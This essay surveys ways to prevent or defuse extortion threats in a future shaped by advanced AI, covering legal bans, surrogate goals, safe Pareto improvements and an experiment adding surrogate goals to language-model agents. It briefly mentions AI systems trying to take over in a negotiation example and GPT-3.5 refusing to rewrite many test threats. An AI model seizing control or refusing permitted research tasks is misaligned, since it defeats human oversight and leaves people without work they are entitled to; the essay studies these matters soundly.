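MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% for the future's expected value sets s-risks aside, so it leaves out the worst of what threats could do. By the earlier formula, if F is between 0.05 and 0.1 and bads count 4 to 10 times as much as goods, worst-case executed threats using between about 0.5% and 2.4% of resources would cancel the whole expected value. These percentages are averages over many possible futures, so a small chance of very widespread threats could have the same effect. Nobody has shown that threats would reach this level.

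Readers have criticised the *Better Futures* series for paying too little attention to futures that are worse than nothing. Its basic model multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future if humanity survives. If that value were negative, a higher chance of survival would make things worse. In a comment on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), a reader called JackM argues that survival is good only if the future it leads to is good. MacAskill agrees with the core point and says it partly motivated his work on improving the future. He adds that a world which only narrowly avoids catastrophe is more likely to be going badly in other ways. A related limitation is that the toy model of independent factors cannot represent futures with negative value, because it multiplies numbers between 0 and 1.

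In the 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread*, another reader objected that the series assumes a positive future by default. He thought future people would be so different from those alive now that we should consider the future neutral in expectation. Moorhouse replied with some positions that would justify more optimism, though he thought the series made them less tenable than they first appear, but not hopeless. In one, someone wants their own corner of the universe to go well and only asks that the rest contain nothing morally repugnant, perhaps because trade has ruled it out. Threats are a particular problem for this position, since an executed threat could produce the repugnant things that its holder trusts others to avoid.

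### More groups, more goods and more bads

The number of groups with power affects both how much we can hope for from trade and how dangerous threats are. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the correct view. In the comments on Forethought's summary, OscarD points out that a small group drawn at random might also contain an unusually large share of people with the correct view. Concentrating power therefore makes that share more variable without changing its average. Concentration is still bad on average if trade makes the first few per cent of power worth the most, so that having 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1%. MacAskill confirms that this was the argument he had in mind.

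Moorhouse adds that reasonable views on which extra goods matter less and less tend to be more sensitive to extra bads. If there are particular ways to create a great deal of disvalue, he writes, the expected quantity of bads could grow with the number of actors much as the quantity of goods does. He does not mention threats in that comment, but they fit the pattern. A single ruler has nobody to threaten, but two groups can threaten each other, and ten groups allow 90 combinations of threatener and target. Each additional group also makes it more likely that someone will be willing to make threats.

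This weakens the case for spreading power widely but does not overturn it. More groups also mean more potential trading partners. Moorhouse suggests in the same comment that even people with linear views may multiply their gains more when they have many others to trade with, though he says he has not thought this through. A sole ruler with bad values could also do enormous harm without threatening anyone.

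## Ways to prevent threats or make them harmless

In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill advise people to try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires sacrifices, because most of the moral views they consider lose a lot of value when threats are carried out. A legal ban that worked would stop both the harm from executed threats and the loss of resources to extortion. A policy of refusing all threats protects the target's resources, but any threatener it fails to deter may still carry out the threat. Researchers at or near CLR have mostly pursued a more modest aim. They accept that some threats will happen and look for ways to ensure that these do little or no harm if carried out.

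### Outlawing threats

Most legal systems ban some threats. Threatening a criminal act, especially violence, is often itself a crime, and the law of duress covers contracts that someone signs unwillingly or with no reasonable alternative. Blackmail laws usually require a threat of harm to the victim, and the threshold for harm is high. For example, Alice may lawfully tell Bob that she will be sad unless he gives her money, even if her sadness would distress him.

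Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that none of this rules out value-destroying threats, which suggests to them that the line may be very hard to draw objectively. They also doubt that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would last. If they are right, threats could ruin even a future with laws and courts.

The gap in present law is weak evidence, though. Lawmakers have probably had little reason to close it, since few people today make a living by threatening things that their victims object to only on moral grounds. A law could also avoid the question of motive by banning the worst acts themselves. If nobody may create beings that suffer intensely, a court need not decide whether Alice built her farm for its produce or to make Bob pay her to close it. Such a law would cover harms that nearly every moral view condemns, but it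 would do little for people with unusual values, because banning everything that anyone finds abhorrent would leave very little legal. Another problem with broad bans, mentioned in the essay, is that a majority may outlaw things it cares little about but a minority values highly.

Getting everyone to agree to a ban is harder. In the earlier example, Alice demands 30 units, and if she carries out her threat, she loses 5 and Bob loses 50. Suppose Bob refuses with probability 0.2. On average, Alice gains 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5, or 23, and Bob loses 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50, or 34. Both would be better off with a ban if Bob paid her between 23 and 34 units to accept it, but then he would be paying her not to threaten him. Groups would find a ban easier to accept before they know who will be able to threaten whom, since each would then expect to lose more from threats than it gained. However, some may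 know from the start that they have little to fear, perhaps because they care about very few things, and a ban would only take away a source of income for them.

The ban would also have to survive as some groups grew stronger than others. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse suggests that two great powers could jointly build an AI-controlled military to enforce a deal between them. A similar force might be able to uphold a ban. OscarD, commenting on Forethought's summary of that essay, would prefer the United States and China to build a single superintelligence together, with each having some influence over it. He counts war and threats among the costs of letting rival powers settle space separately, and he thinks moral trade is easier inside one agent that is uncertain between moral views than between two agents. A shared superintelligence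 would remove threats between the two countries, but they would have to reach agreement first, and any mistake in the system's values would affect everything it controlled.

### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to change what Alice threatens. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (CLR, 2018) develops an idea he credits to the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. In its example, Bob wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so someone could extort money from him by threatening to kill him. To protect himself, Bob adopts an extra goal unrelated to anything he values, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. He now tries to maximise U + V, where U measures how good an outcome is by his original goals and V is strongly negative if such a sphere exists.

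Alice can now threaten to make the sphere. Bob hates the idea, so he may well give in. But if he refuses and she carries out the threat, she makes a useless platinum sphere and Bob stays alive.

Suppose that in the worked example Alice loses 5 units by making the sphere, as she did by inflicting the original harm, and that Bob minds the sphere as much as he minded that harm, so he still refuses with probability 0.2. Alice still gains as much from extortion as before, 23 units on average. Bob's average loss, measured by his original goals, falls from 34 to 24 because carrying out the threat no longer harms him. The remaining 24 units are resources he hands over. Targets who refuse more often benefit more. If Bob refused 80% of the time, his average loss would fall from 46 to 6.

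In the essay's example, executed threats use 1% of all resources and make the future slightly worse than extinction. With the same change, those threats would produce only platinum spheres, and the future would keep 99% of its value.

The new goal must not distract Bob from his other goals when nobody is threatening him, which is why Baumann picks an object that does not normally occur in nature. Alternatively, Bob could object to the sphere only when someone makes it to carry out a threat. He would then need a reliable way to tell threats from offers of trade, which brings back the problem of the baseline. Alice might also strengthen her threat by threatening both to make the sphere and to kill Bob. This is less likely if Bob's objection grows without limit as the sphere gets larger, because she can then threaten to make a bigger one instead.

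Alice must also believe that Bob has changed. If he only pretends to care about the sphere, she may realize this and threaten his life instead. If he does care but she thinks he is bluffing, she will also threaten his life, though he is then no worse off than if he had never adopted the goal. Once he has the goal, he has a reason to keep it secret, because nobody will threaten to make a sphere without knowing that he minds. Baumann notes that it is therefore easier to announce the change before making it. The problem may be smaller for AI systems, since a threatener might be able to simulate the target faithfully, or developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start.

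Finally, threats against Bob should be exactly as attractive as they were before. If the sphere is much easier to make than the original harm, more people will try to extort him. If it is much harder, threateners lose income and may punish him to discourage others from doing the same. They would target his life, because he does not yet care about spheres when he decides whether to adopt the goal. The right balance is hard to find and can shift, since better mining, for example, might make platinum cheap. Baumann suggests that Bob could adopt a rule that picks a surrogate to suit the circumstances. He also suggests adopting a surrogate before trying tougher measures, such as a commitment never to give in, so that any punishment for those falls on the surrogate.

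Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objects that the trick undermines itself. Once Bob cares about spheres, he has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to get rid of it. Baumann replies that Bob could commit to keeping his new goals, though he admits it is unclear how. An agent that follows updateless decision theory would not need to change its goals. It would treat threats to make the sphere as serious because that is part of the policy that looked best in advance.

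Surrogate goals would be harder to use in a bargain over the galaxies because many groups would be involved. Suppose a hundred groups care about animals and each adopts an unrelated surrogate goal. Alice can pressure only one group by threatening its surrogate, but she can pressure all of them by threatening animals, so she may prefer to threaten animals. If all the groups share one surrogate, those that care only a little about animals may lose out because of threats that would otherwise have targeted others. Baumann suggests that groups with similar goals adopt similar surrogates. He does not know how the groups would agree on such a scheme, and some of them might gain by departing from it.

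### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a concept that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if it does so no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken to explain why safety matters. Two drivers are heading towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. They could avoid a crash by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. But if each expects the other to swerve, neither will see the coin toss as an improvement, and a driver who expects to swerve has a reason to claim they won't.

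In "Chicken with Concede", Dan has a third option, conceding, which gives Carol 8 and him 0 whatever she does. Swerving is always better for him, so neither driver expects him to concede. Yet conceding produces 8 units in total, and no other outcome produces more than 6. If the drivers can make binding agreements and pay each other, they can share the extra. They agree to each secretly write "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper and then act according to what both have written. In the payoffs below, Carol's comes first.

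| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | New payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "Dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 on average | Draw lots: both dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
| Carol "Dare", Dan "Swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Dan concedes and Carol pays him 3 |
| Carol "Swerve", Dan "Dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Dan concedes and Carol pays him 5 |
| Both write "Swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Dan concedes and Carol pays him 4 |

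Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same strategic choice as before and should choose the same way. For instance, both games have an equilibrium in which each driver dares one time in six. The drivers don't have to agree on who would have won. Whatever they write, neither expects to do worse than in the original game, and a clash gives each of them an average payoff of −2 instead of −9.

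The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda describes another kind of SPI, in which parties make their usual demands but agree to look for a less destructive fallback if those demands are incompatible. In its example, two AI systems are negotiating over what values to give a successor. One demands 50% of the influence over those values, and the other demands 80%. By default, one of them would set off a doomsday device. With the fallback, both still try to take over, but neither uses the device.

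Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often SPIs exist by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. An SPI existed in 46.3% of games when players could write down choices and pay each other, as Carol and Dan do, and in 9.0% when they could not make payments. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, in which players send representatives to play for them and can give those representatives goals that differ from their own, an SPI existed in 6.4% of games.

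Most of the improvement from payments is one-sided. In 33% of all games, only one player could gain, and the other would be as well off as before. Games in which both could gain rose only from about 8% to 13%. The calculations also assume that players can transfer any amount of value without loss, which groups with very different moral views may be unable to do. Since the games are random, these percentages are weak evidence of how many real threats an SPI could make less harmful.

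The same paper proposes using an outsider when payments between the players are not enough. In ordinary Chicken with the payoffs above, the drivers could promise never to crash. If both wrote "Dare", they would instead pay an outsider the 24 units that a crash would have destroyed, so each would still get −9. They would sell the right to this payment in advance and split the proceeds. If each writes "Dare" one time in six, the right is worth two-thirds of a unit, and selling it at that price raises their combined average payoff from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game allows. But the buyer must be unable to influence the drivers, and a bargain that includes every powerful group may leave no such outsider.

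### What could stop parties from using them

Parties that would all gain from an SPI may still fail to adopt one. Several SPIs are often available, and each party may hold out for the one that suits it best. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments make this problem harder, because they create more ways to divide the gains.

Making conflict less harmful may also encourage people to bargain more aggressively, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. Suppose Bob decides how often to refuse threats, knowing that refusal will lead only to a platinum sphere. Under his original goals he has no reason to give in, so he will always refuse. Alice will foresee this and go back to threatening what he really cares about. CLR's agenda therefore suggests that a surrogate goal may have to come before any other bargaining commitment, so that whoever decides how to respond to threats actually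 minds the surrogate harm. It leaves open exactly what assurance the other side would require.

Early commitments could rule out SPIs. The agenda gives the example of AI developers who forbid their system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, no human would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone. Waiting too long is also risky, because another party may commit first. CLR considers it likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, that advanced AI systems will use SPIs without special encouragement.

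### An experiment with language models

Some practical questions about surrogate goals can be studied experimentally. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models respond to a harmless threat exactly as they would to a harmful one. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. In one example, Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. In the surrogate version, she says she will burn $100 of her own money instead.

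The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with both kinds of threat and compared four methods. The simplest explained the surrogate goal in the prompt. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses. The third used scaffolding, software that prompts the model several times. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth combined this scaffolding with fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

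With fine-tuning, the model's responses to surrogate threats most closely matched its original responses to ordinary threats. Scaffolding came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The team also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where the model could save money from burning but nobody had made a threat. Scaffolding changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it did not. Oesterheld and colleagues concluded that scaffolding was the best method overall.

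The models they tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, so its scaffolding results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models' original responses also depended partly on the prompts. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones, so the researchers adjusted the instructions until the responses varied enough to test.

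The experiment measured how consistently the models responded, but no threatener in it had to choose a target. If Bob's agent gives in equally often to harmful and harmless threats, Alice has no reason to choose a harmless one. Bob could instruct his agent to give in less often to harmful threats, but if Alice ignored or misunderstood the surrogate goal, she might carry out a harmful threat that the agent would otherwise have given in to. The researchers suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.
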